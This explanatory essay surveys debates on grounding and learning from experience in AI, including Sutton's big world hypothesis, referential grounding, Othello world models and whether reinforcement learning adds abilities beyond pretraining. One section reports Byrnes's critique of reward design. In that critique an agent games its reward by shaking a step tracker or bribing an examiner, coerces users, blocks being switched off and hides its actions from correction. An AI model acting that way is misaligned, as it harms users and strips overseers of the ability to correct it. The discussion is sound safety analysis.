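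Patel answered by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on seal hunting in the Arctic. A hunter has to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it isn't poisonous. No individual could reason all this out, so each generation has to begin by imitating its elders. Sutton accepted this account but called such learning a small addition to trial and error. The two men disagree partly because they want to explain different things. Patel wants to know how people, unlike squirrels, came to make semiconductors.

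Karpathy cites the zebra, which can run almost from birth, as evidence against the idea that animals learn from experience alone. He regards pretraining as a crude but practical substitute for evolution, one that gives a model a starting point it could not reach through its own trial and error.

This is a good reply to Sutton's use of animals, but it only partly justifies learning from text. Evolution tested the zebra's built-in knowledge by keeping what helped its ancestors survive and reproduce, but a sentence can stay on the internet even if no one has ever acted on it successfully. Evolution also works partly by supplying rewards. In the comments under his post, Byrnes gives the example of our fear of heights, which makes cliffs unpleasant and leaves each person to learn how to keep away from them.

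### The big world hypothesis

When Patel asked how an agent could absorb everything a new employee picks up at work, Sutton answered with the big world hypothesis, which holds that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent then cannot represent the best policy, even with unlimited data. Javed had presented the hypothesis in a March 2023 talk, which Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* summarises, and he and Sutton published a paper on it in 2024.

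Sutton's simplest reason for believing this is that the world contains other agents. Javed adds that the two largest AI systems in the world could not fully model each other, because each would be as complex as the other. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) had made the related point that an agent is part of its environment, so an exact model of the environment would have to include a complete model of the agent itself. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give a formal version in which this constrains an agent no matter how much capacity it has.

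If an agent can only ever have an approximation of the world, the most useful approximation depends on which part of the world it is in. A new employee has to learn what particular clients like and how one company works, and nobody could have taught them all of it beforehand. Sutton concludes that an agent must always keep learning. Javed mentions people who lose the sense of how their body is positioned. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet.

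The hypothesis is a good reason for an agent to keep adapting, but it doesn't settle whether the weights have to change. A language model can also adapt by keeping notes about a user in its context, the text it works from. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers from the investment firm Sequoia, suggested that weights could hold general skills while the context held personal details. Javed agreed that some information could stay in the context but insisted that the weights must change too. He acknowledged that some already do. The coding tool Cursor, for example, updates its code-completion model with data from many users. But a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

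When a model learns from one person at a time, new examples can destroy what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers this "totally curable". He would give each weight its own step size, which determines how far an example can move it. The network would learn these step sizes so that most weights barely move. He would also keep adding units with random weights, because a network gradually uses up the random variety it started with. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop such methods. Javed doesn't think they could simply apply them to an existing language model, because a network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. The methods therefore still have to be shown to work in a network that large.

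### Simulators that people build

Sutton also concludes from the hypothesis that training on synthetic data is "a big mistake". A program that generates data can only describe a small world, and he thinks what it leaves out will matter. It won't include the wear in a particular robot's motors or what the investors across the table are thinking.

Javed objects that synthetic data depends on human experts. Suppose someone wants a drone that finds its way by echoes, as a bat does. To generate useful data, engineers would first have to work out how such a drone should hear and fly, whereas a real drone could learn this from its own flights.

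Huang objected that several newer self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation, with some further training for real roads, and that this had worked very well. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulation. He assumed that they had trained a car in it, found too large a gap between the simulation and reality, corrected the simulation and tried again, probably several times. The engineers were then the ones learning from the real world, and they passed on what they learned by hand. Javed wants the agent to do this itself. He accepts simulators as long as agents learn them from their own experience and can correct them when they are wrong.

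This reply is persuasive about cost. If every skill needs a team of engineers to build a simulator, agents will learn only the skills that justify the expense. But it includes the concession that the cars learned to drive, so it gives little support to Sutton's stronger claim that simulations are wrong in ways that matter. A simulator can leave out almost everything and still include what a task depends on. For example, copies of websites contain no passengers or aircraft, but training on them has improved agents' performance on live sites.

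Other researchers who take the hypothesis seriously also find small worlds useful. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for small sets of abstract states that allow nearly optimal decisions in environments too large to model exactly. Kumar (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, describes what a simulated environment would need to test continual learning methods.

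*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that models will converge on the same representation of reality as they grow. If that is right, a simulator learned from enough data might match the world so well that an agent trained in it could act in reality straight away. This argument applies only to learned simulators, not to hand-built ones.

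### Who sets the goal?

An agent that keeps learning after release needs a reward that stays suitable as its behaviour changes. Silver and Sutton list dozens of signals that could serve, including profit, exam results and energy consumption. An agent that pursued only one would be a poor general assistant, so Silver and Sutton propose that users steer the reward. A neural network would combine the user's requests and the measured signals into a single number, which would be the reward. For "improve my fitness", it might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it might be the user's exam results.

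In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of signals *sᵢ* with weights *wᵢ*. Learning then takes place on two levels:

$$\max_{w}\;F(\pi_w),\qquad \pi_w=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\sum_i w_i\,s_{i,t}\Big]$$

At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy π that earns the most reward over time under the current weights. At the upper level, the system adjusts the weights to increase *F*, the user's satisfaction with the result. If the assistant increases the user's step count but leaves them exhausted, the user complains and the system gives more weight to sleep. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback can direct a great deal of learning. They say this feedback could often correct a bad reward before it did serious harm, though they don't claim it guarantees a safe agent.

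Byrnes agrees with them that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience, but he thinks this plan would produce dangerous agents. A very capable agent could raise the step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise and preventing them from switching the agent off. It could improve the exam results by bribing the examiner. Choosing among combinations of signals doesn't help if every combination rewards something like this, and Byrnes calls the set of possible rewards a "snake pit". Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the user into expressing it.

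This is also a problem of grounding. The tracker's count comes from the world, so a reward based on it meets Silver and Sutton's definition. But the count reflects the tracker's movement, which is connected with the user's fitness only while the user is wearing the tracker and walking.

A better reward might still not give the agent the intended goal. An agent that plans ahead judges its plans by its value function, which it learned from past rewards and which may be wrong about situations it has never met. Byrnes compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug, even though taking it would be highly rewarding, because they have learned to value other things and don't want to become addicts. We approve of their refusal, but a developer who had written the reward would find the agent pursuing something other than what the reward specified.

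In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver replies that the system would adapt. If an agent told to make paperclips began to cause people distress, their feedback would change its reward long before it had covered the world in paperclips. Silver adds that this needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes accepts that developers can correct today's agents by switching them off, changing the reward and trying again. He expects this to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction, because it will treat the correction as an obstacle and may hide what it is doing. His objection therefore depends on how capable the agent is, and it does not rule out the health assistant as a near-term product.

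Byrnes's worry also depends on where an agent's behaviour comes from. He has in mind agents that learn practically all of it through reinforcement learning. He is less worried about current language models because they get most of their behaviour from human text, so he largely accepts their apparent kindness as real. Sutton sees this reliance on human text as a limit that agents will have to outgrow. On Byrnes's account, we would then lose our main reason to trust them, and nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would give us another.

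## The view that text and human feedback can already ground a model

Sutton objects that a language model learns what people say and not how the world responds. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model can connect to the world through text if people also correct its answers. Much of their argument responds to a well-known thought experiment about an octopus.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who message each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps into the cable. It can't see the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how each castaway will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers one castaway in the other's place.

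The octopus can handle small talk. If the remaining castaway reports building a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can offer congratulations, because it has learned how people respond to good news. But when a bear attacks and the castaway asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on paper or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker wants to communicate. They conclude that no system could learn meaning from form alone.

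The story is out of date as a prediction about how language models would perform. Models have been trained on far more text about bears and sticks than two castaways would ever telegraph, and they can give sensible advice about both. But the story's conclusion about meaning doesn't depend on that prediction. A sceptic can accept that a chatbot's advice is excellent and still hold that only the reader connects the advice with real bears.

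*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) ranks five kinds of experience from which a system could learn language: small collections of text, text from the whole web, perception, action with a body, and life among other people. Each adds something that the previous ones lack. A text can mention that a suitcase is heavy, and a video can show someone straining to lift it, but a person who picks it up finds out how heavy it is. Asking a stranger for help with it teaches them how to make a request that works. Bisk and colleagues argue that nobody could learn language from the radio, from television or by themselves. By this ranking, an agent that books flights from screenshots gets a little perception, a little action and hardly any social experience.

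The ranking concerns how much a system can learn about what words mean, and it doesn't settle what a system needs for its words to refer to anything.

### How an internal state comes to be about something

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can answer the sceptic. Harnad proposed sensorimotor grounding, which links a word to an image or a movement within the same system but doesn't explain what connects the image of a horse with horses. Linking a word to other words, to a database or to another speaker's words doesn't explain its connection to the world either.

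Their account of reference comes from theories that philosophers developed mainly for brains. To represent a thing, an internal state has to meet two conditions. The first is that it carries information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. But every effect carries information about its cause, so this condition alone would make every effect a representation. It also doesn't explain how a belief that there is a fire can be mistaken, because smoke meets the condition and can't be mistaken.

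The second condition is that the state must have the *function* of carrying that information, which makes error possible. On the theory they adopt, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is still there. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. Evolution likewise kept certain cells in the visual cortex because they respond to edges. Some drawings make these cells respond where there is no edge, and the cells then misrepresent what is there. Learning can also give states functions, by keeping some and discarding others.

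A model trained on text meets the first condition indirectly. People see Paris and write about it, so their writing depends partly on what Paris is like, and the model's states depend on that writing. People often learn indirectly too. Most have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have read or heard about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model depends on people for all its information, which they call a substantial difference from the biological case.

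The second condition is harder to meet. In pretraining, the correct prediction is whatever token comes next in the text. If a story puts the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the correct prediction is "Berlin", so success seems to depend only on the text.

Fine-tuning on human feedback introduces a different standard. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives two answers, Sydney and Canberra. A person told to favour accurate answers looks it up and chooses Canberra. In a common version of the method, a second model learns to predict people's preferences from many such choices, and its scores serve as the reward. This reward makes the states that helped produce "Canberra" more likely to persist, partly because of a fact about Australia. If the model later answers "Sydney", one of its states has failed to do what training selected it to do.

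The model doesn't have to be very accurate to be grounded. Prey animals often flee when no predator is near, because a false alarm is less harmful than a missed attack, but their alarm is still about predators.

The argument depends on how closely people's preferences follow the truth. A rater who believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward the wrong answer, and one who can't check a medical claim may reward whichever answer sounds more confident. The internal states that a model keeps after tuning on such ratings may have the function of tracking what convinces raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects where the tuning emphasised factual accuracy, which is sensible but excludes many subjects.

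Another possibility is that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to answer like a careful writer, without selecting internal states for the information they carry about Australia. To rule this out, researchers would have to track particular states through fine-tuning and show that they survived because of that information.

### Can prediction alone be enough?

The 2023 preprint of *The Vector Grounding Problem* suggested very cautiously that pretraining alone might ground a model in narrow domains such as board games. A 2025 revision develops this into a full argument. People can describe the same situation in many ways. Suppose a collection of texts describes 1,000 situations in 10,000 ways each. A network that memorised the collection would have to store ten million descriptions, while one that represented the situations would need only 1,000 states and some general rules of phrasing. Training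 a network of limited size to predict text therefore favours states that track the situations the text describes.

The main evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict the next move from the moves so far, once on about 140,000 real games and once on millions of artificial ones. The training data contained only moves, not the rules or pictures of the board. The researchers then trained a small additional network for each of the 64 squares to predict from the main network's internal state whether the square was black, white or empty. These small networks had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% when the main network had random weights.

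Reading a state in this way shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested this by altering the internal state so that a disc changed owner. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so it was using that information. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* extends the work to seven language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, and finds that they all learn the board layout.

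Othello is an unusually favourable case because its rules are exact and the list of moves determines the colour of every square. A description of Paris, by contrast, leaves out almost everything about the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games are special. In a post written after the paper came out in February 2026, they still call the argument from prediction more tentative than the one from fine-tuning.

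The revision also changes the role of examples in a prompt. If a prompt lists some colour words with their numerical codes and asks for the next code, the model's answer can be right or wrong about a colour. The preprint treated such prompts as a separate source of temporary functions. The revision includes them in the argument from pretraining, on the grounds that predicting many kinds of text teaches a model to learn new tasks.

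### The sensorigraph

Coelho Mollo and Millière use an imaginary device, the sensorigraph, to test whether a camera or a body would provide what text can't. The device records everything a person senses and every movement they make throughout their life. A model then trains on these recordings by predicting each moment from the ones before.

A model trained to predict recordings of what other people see and do would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick, so it would have full sensorimotor grounding. It would also have much more information about the world than a model trained on text, and would probably speak better. But more detailed recordings don't by themselves give the model's states the function of representing football accurately, rather than just predicting the next moment of the recording.

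A language model doesn't need a body to be grounded if human feedback can give its states new functions. Having a body also isn't enough. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model divides a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and separate software moves the robot. If the robot drops the apple, the language model's weights don't change, so the robot's successes and failures can't give the model's states new functions.

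Newer systems such as RT-2 and OpenVLA start from a pretrained model and train the same network further to turn images and instructions into movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this further training can strengthen the model's existing grounding, because it favours states that carry information about, say, where the apple is. But this somewhat weakens their contrast with the sensorigraph, because RT-2 and OpenVLA learned mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, which is also a way of predicting recordings. The difference would have to be that people chose demonstrations that succeeded. Reinforcement learning fits the account better, because the agent's own successes and failures determine which states the agent keeps.

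### What a copied website selects for

On this account, an agent that trains on FlyUnified can acquire new functions, because the results of its actions change its weights. The remaining difficulty is that these functions concern the copy's records. A state's function comes from whatever explains why the state survived, and on FlyUnified states survive because of their effects on those records.

Suppose that every aircraft on the copy has six seats per row, so seat F is always by a window. Training will reward a state that tracks the letter F. On a wider aircraft, where F is in the middle, the agent will book the wrong seat. The state is still doing exactly what training selected it to do, even though we would naturally say that the agent is mistaken about aircraft. Similarly, the states of the seekers that learned to surf on boxes never acquired the function of tracking real boxes.

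Other states of the agent could have a function that extends beyond the copy of United's site. The date of "next Friday" depends on the same calendar on both sites, so a reward on the copy can favour a state because it tracks something the two sites share. Pretraining and human feedback may also have made the agent's state for "Chicago" refer to the city before the agent saw the copy, in which case the training uses an existing connection.

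Success on the copy can't show whether an agent's state tracks the letter F or windows, because both get the same reward there. A developer could distinguish them by varying the seat maps. So the claim that a state's function extends beyond the simulator needs evidence about what the state tracks when the simulator and the real thing differ.

A booking reward also differs from a rater's judgement because it scores an outcome rather than a statement. The statement "Seat 12F is by the window" is true if it fits the world, whereas the instruction "book a window seat" asks for a change in the world. The preprint left open whether success at such goals could give a model's words their reference. The revision is more encouraging, since an agent that acts well often needs accurate information about what it is acting on. However, that information need not correspond to human concepts. In their 2026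 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model may track features that matter for reward but divide up the world in a way alien to us.

### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models bypass Harnad's problem by using text that people have already grounded. They compare two ways of getting from a question to claims about the world. For a person in situation *h*, P_human(*h*) is the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(*h*) is the set that a reader takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

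$$P_{\mathrm{AI}}(h)\subseteq P_{\mathrm{human}}(h)$$

which means that it makes no claim outside the human set. One of their examples of failure is an Air Canada chatbot that described a refund policy for bereaved passengers that the airline didn't have. People can also connect language with the world through experience, but the model's route has no such link. In their view, a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, not that it is.

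Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the model's connection with Paris runs through people. The dispute is over whether an indirect connection is enough for grounding. Floridi and colleagues call it parasitic, but a reader's knowledge of uranium depends on other people in the same way. They answer that human language rests on perception, bodily skill and accountability to other speakers, none of which a model has. These differences are real, but they concern the other things a person can do rather than the connection with uranium.

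They also object to the argument from human feedback on the grounds that a model doesn't understand reward as a reason and bears no responsibility for its answers. But a system can acquire a function without understanding why, as the cells that detect edges did through evolution.

Their treatment of interactive training is harder to follow. They say that a system would be on the way to a solution if it developed its own causal connections with the world, perhaps by interacting with a limited domain. They also grant that training like that of Carta and colleagues improves the match between language and action. Yet they deny that current robots are grounded, because robots process digital data and lack the kind of experience people have. If grounding requires that experience, no amount of success in an environment can show that a system has it, and the dispute is about experience as well as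 reference.

Floridi and colleagues' definition of soundness creates a similar problem. If an agent learned something true by acting, and no reliable text supported it, its claim would count as a hallucination. They accept that a hallucination in their sense can be true, but that makes their definition poorly suited to judging what an agent learns from an environment.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models borrow reference but thinks the debate oversimplifies it. The word "Paris" may remind one person of the Louvre and another of a childhood trip, and neither can inspect the other's thoughts. We judge that both mean the same city because they distinguish it from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and draw suitable conclusions. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile. Human conversations leave traces of such profiles in text, and training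 turns the recurring traces into patterns of weights and activity in the model. The surrounding words then select the right pattern, so a sentence about the Louvre activates the one for the French city rather than the Texan one.

Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference without human understanding. This account is better than one based on a single link between word and object at explaining how a model can handle the same name in different contexts. But a profile learned from text can be out of date. If a restaurant in Paris closed yesterday, the model needs new information to find out, and an agent that can open the restaurant's booking page has a way to get it.

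Grindrod (2024) questions the standard itself, and would judge models by theories of what makes language meaningful, not what makes mental states meaningful. On this view, a model's sentence can get its meaning from the language it belongs to, even if the model has no suitable mental states. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts referential grounding as the right target, but argues that language can provide only concepts about grounding, while grounding itself is something organisms achieve.

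A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's post raises the opposite worry, that their conditions are too easy to meet. Engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller to guide successful behaviour, so it might meet them too. Coelho Mollo and Millière already say that content grounded in this way doesn't imply understanding or consciousness. If a controller does qualify, referential grounding is easy to achieve, and we learn little about how much a model knows by showing that it has it.

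### What models recover from text

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured part of that knowledge in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They asked versions of ChatGPT and Google's models the same questions that people had answered in rating about 4,400 words. In one set of ratings, 829 people rated features such as how pleasant or familiar a word is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word names through each sense and through actions with different parts of the body.

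The models agreed with people most on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, less on sensory features and least on movement. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on features related to vision. This is what we would expect from the ranking by Bisk and colleagues, but the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) found that models trained on images still differed from people in how they handled an object's orientation and what someone could do with it.

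These tests measure sensorimotor knowledge rather than reference. Someone blind from birth can refer to red things without knowing what red looks like, and a model may likewise refer to a ball while giving poor answers about how it feels to throw one.

Text preserves some of the structure of what people perceive. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few colour words with codes for their amounts of red, green and blue, and it did well at producing codes for other colours. It also learned direction words from a few examples in small worlds drawn with text characters, even when the researchers rotated the worlds so that familiar associations no longer fitted.

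However, structure alone doesn't determine what a word refers to. Turning a colour wheel by a third keeps neighbouring colours next to each other but puts green where red was. GPT-3 needed the examples in the prompt to connect its pattern of colour words with particular codes. An environment could provide such a connection by showing which action or observation goes with which word.

An October 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, examined how a connection of this kind develops during training. The team used one token for a word in a description of the scene and a different token for the same word in speech. At the start of training, a model therefore had no reason to connect a book in the scene with the spoken word "book". The researchers measured how much a matching scene helped it to predict the spoken word. In simplified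 form, this is

$$G=\log_2\frac{p(\text{word}\mid\text{matching scene})}{p(\text{word}\mid\text{other scene})}$$

If a matching scene raises the probability of a word from 5% to 20%, for example, the gain is two bits. Wu and colleagues found a positive gain, larger than expected from how often the tokens occur together. They traced it to attention heads in the middle layers, which collect information about the scene and carry it to the point where the model predicts the next word. Disabling some of these heads made the predictions worse. They also found the effect in models that received images.

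Floridi and colleagues reply that a scene made of words or pixels is still a representation, so the model has learned to connect representations with each other. That is a fair objection to treating the result as proof of reference, but the experiment still identifies a mechanism that could connect words with observations from an environment. Unlike a website, the scenes didn't respond to the model's actions.

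## What reinforcement learning adds to what a model has read

Training a language model in an environment that responds to its actions usually makes it better at the tasks there. The training may teach the model things it had never read, or it may only make the model use what it had already learned from text. Carta and colleagues ran the first direct test of this question in 2023, and researchers began to dispute it in earnest in 2025.

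### A room described in words

The test took place in BabyAI-Text, a simulated room of eight by eight tiles containing coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. The agent reads a goal, such as "go to the green ball", and eight other objects in the room are irrelevant to it. The agent perceives the room only through text descriptions of the area in front of it, such as "You see a green ball 3 steps forward". It can turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop or toggle (which opens doors). It earns a reward only for reaching the goal, and earns more if it takes fewer steps.

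The agent was Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million weights. The program scores each of the six commands by multiplying the probabilities the model gives its tokens, then divides each score by the total to get the probability of choosing that command. If "turn left" scores 0.02 and the other five scores add up to 0.02, the agent turns left half the time. Even before training, the agent is therefore more likely to choose a command that sounds sensible after the description.

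Carta and colleagues trained the model for 1.5 million steps on a mixture of tasks, from walking to an object to finding the key for a locked door. It succeeded 80% of the time after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. A network of the same design, with random weights in all but its first layer, still succeeded less than 20% of the time at the end of training. Another agent received the room as a grid of numbers, which is easier to learn from than text, and almost reached 40%.

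Before the training, Flan-T5 succeeded at these tasks 11% of the time, less often than an agent choosing commands at random (15%). But pretraining had given it a large head start in learning. It already favoured the movement commands when the goal was to go somewhere, and adding useless commands such as "sleep" and "think" did not slow its learning. In one test situation it strongly preferred the wrong command at first, but training corrected this in fewer than 100 updates.

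The team also compared reinforcement learning with imitation on one task, walking to an object, with 400,000 steps of data for each model. The model that learned from reward succeeded 82% of the time. A model that imitated a scripted bot reached 73%, although the bot never failed. A third model, which imitated the moves of the reward-trained one, reached 69%. The advantage for trial and error is modest, given only two training runs and margins of seven or eight points on the imitators' scores.

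### New words and new tasks

Carta and colleagues then changed the words or the task without any further training.

| Change | After training | Before training | Random commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 11% | 15% |
| Unfamiliar nouns for the objects | 87% | 9% | 15% |
| Invented words for objects and colours | 88% | 11% | 15% |
| Synonyms for the commands | 12% | 2% | 15% |
| A new task: pick up two objects in order | 12% | 2% | 5% |
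| Everything in French (walking to an object only) | 2% | 3% | 30% |

The trained model walks to a "faze dax" about as reliably as to a red key, so it has learned something about directions and distances that doesn't depend on the objects. This is good evidence of functional grounding for words such as "forward" and "steps". However, the paper's main text reports a 13% drop for the invented words rather than similar reliability.

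However, success fell to 12% when the commands were replaced with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward". This is no better than chance, though Carta and colleagues take it as a sign that grounding extends slightly to synonyms, because the original model did even worse. When prompted, Flan-T5 had identified the old and new commands as having the same meaning, but the trained model could not use this equivalence. Training seems to have tied the skill to specific wording more than to meaning.

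The model failed the new task of picking up two objects in order, but this is weak evidence of whether it can combine skills that it has mastered. It had practised picking up one object and then walking to another, yet succeeded only 22% of the time when the instruction used "then" and 17% when it used "after".

Two other projects from this period extended the approach to simulated homes. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan and colleagues, 2024), which also used a cooking game, corrected a bias in the scoring. Every extra token multiplies a command's score by a number below 1, which favors short commands regardless of merit, so the team adjusted the scores for length. LLaRP (2023), by Szot and colleagues at Apple, froze the language model and used reinforcement learning to train only the smaller parts that fed it camera images and turned its output into actions. It completed 42% of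 1,000 unfamiliar tasks, 1.7 times the rate of the systems it was compared with. Because the language model never changed, LLaRP shows how much an agent can gain just by learning to use what a model has read.

### One try or 256

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current reinforcement learning does little more than this even when it changes all the weights. They compared models before and after training by pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* tries at a problem is correct. If each try succeeds with probability *p*,

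$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Training can raise a model's single-try accuracy without giving it a new ability. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its tries has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent tries. If training raises its single-try accuracy to 50%, users will notice a large improvement, but the model could already solve the problem.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers collect *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones and calculate how often a random selection of *k* would include a correct one:

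$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With one correct answer among four, for example, a random pair includes it half the time.

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on competition mathematics and tested it on problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Solved in one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
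| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became almost three times as accurate on the first try, but the range of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. On a 30-problem olympiad qualifying exam, a trained model of the same size solved 19 problems at least once, while the model it was trained from solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with diagrams. Their explanation is that almost everything a model tries during training is something it was already inclined to write, so reward makes familiar solutions more likely and makes the rare ones that would have solved other problems even rarer.

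Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k, since a model may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. They also tested a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, and it solved more problems than its own starting model at every number of tries. So a model of this size can gain new abilities after pretraining, but in these experiments it gained them by imitating a stronger model.

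*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this account with 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training, though the starting model could solve all 29 within 64 tries. The paper adds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that no later training can bring out an ability that pretraining did not supply.

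Taken literally, that claim is hard to test. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so with unlimited tries it would eventually write any solution. Whether an ability was "already there" therefore depends on how many tries we allow, and an answer that appears once in a billion tries is useless in practice. The evidence from Yue and colleagues also comes from tasks in which the model writes one answer and is graded once. They suggest that repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they found.

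### Combining known steps

The best counter-evidence comes from tasks that require a model to combine things it can already do separately. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model individual ways of transforming a string of characters. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to apply these transformations one after another in combinations it had not seen, including longer chains than it had practised. The skill carried over to a different kind of task if the model already knew the separate steps of that task. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these effects. ProRL (2025), a project at Nvidia, likewise reported that much longer reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve some problems that the starting model had failed even with a great many tries.

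Other teams did not get the same effect. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to combine steps but could not create that ability without some examples of combinations. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models mostly failed to combine mathematical skills that had been strengthened separately.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. Qu trained three small models to carry out two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Each model learned to do both operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined two to four operations, even with 64 tries at each.

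Reinforcement learning left two of the models at zero, but the third went on to solve 48% of the problems on the first try. According to its records, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before training began, which gave reinforcement learning enough to start from. When Qu first gave the models 100 examples of combined operations, reinforcement learning improved all three. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, went from 6% to 45% on the first try and from 18% to 48% within 64 tries.

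According to Qu, reinforcement learning amplifies complete solutions that a model already produces occasionally. A model that knows the steps but never combines them first needs a few examples or some luck. If it lacks the steps, it needs to learn them another way. This account is partly uncertain because some models improved at combinations while still failing at the adding operation on its own, so testing the steps separately may miss what a model can do. Qu accepts that such tests have not yet been shown to predict the outcome better than checking whether complete solutions appear.

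The effect also appears outside toy problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second depends on the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with four billion weights reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A model with 30 billion weights reached 78%, compared with 58%.

Nobody outside the developer can check whether a commercial model's "new" method was already in its pretraining text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by writing all of the pretraining text themselves. It consisted of single steps in an invented grammar, where "ae" might shorten to "c" and "bc" to "a". They then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder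 problems one step at a time.

The pretrained model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 tries at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 tries. It had developed shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". These are valid because they combine two grammar steps into one. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts worked less well because those attempts also contained invalid steps, which the model learned too. Reinforcement learning compares successes and failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failures.

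This is a clear case of reinforcement learning producing methods that the starting model almost never used. But the model had learned every rule of the grammar from text. It gained a better way to use those rules, and we can't tell from the experiment whether acting can teach a rule that the text left out.

### Agents that can look things up

An agent with tools can get information between actions. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. An agent limited to one search per try can't do this, however many times it tries. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore measured success against both the number of tries and the number of search rounds in each.

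One copy of a model was trained with reinforcement learning on 200 questions, and another was trained to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. On 100 new questions that needed one search to build on another, with 64 tries per question and up to five rounds per try, the original model solved 77, the copy trained with reinforcement learning solved 81, and the copy trained by imitation solved 73.

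Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what agents can do. The agent's net gain of four questions came from solving five new ones and losing one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not include, the same agent gained three and lost three. The advantage over imitation is more convincing, because the copy trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation-trained copy could not and failed only one that the imitation-trained copy could.

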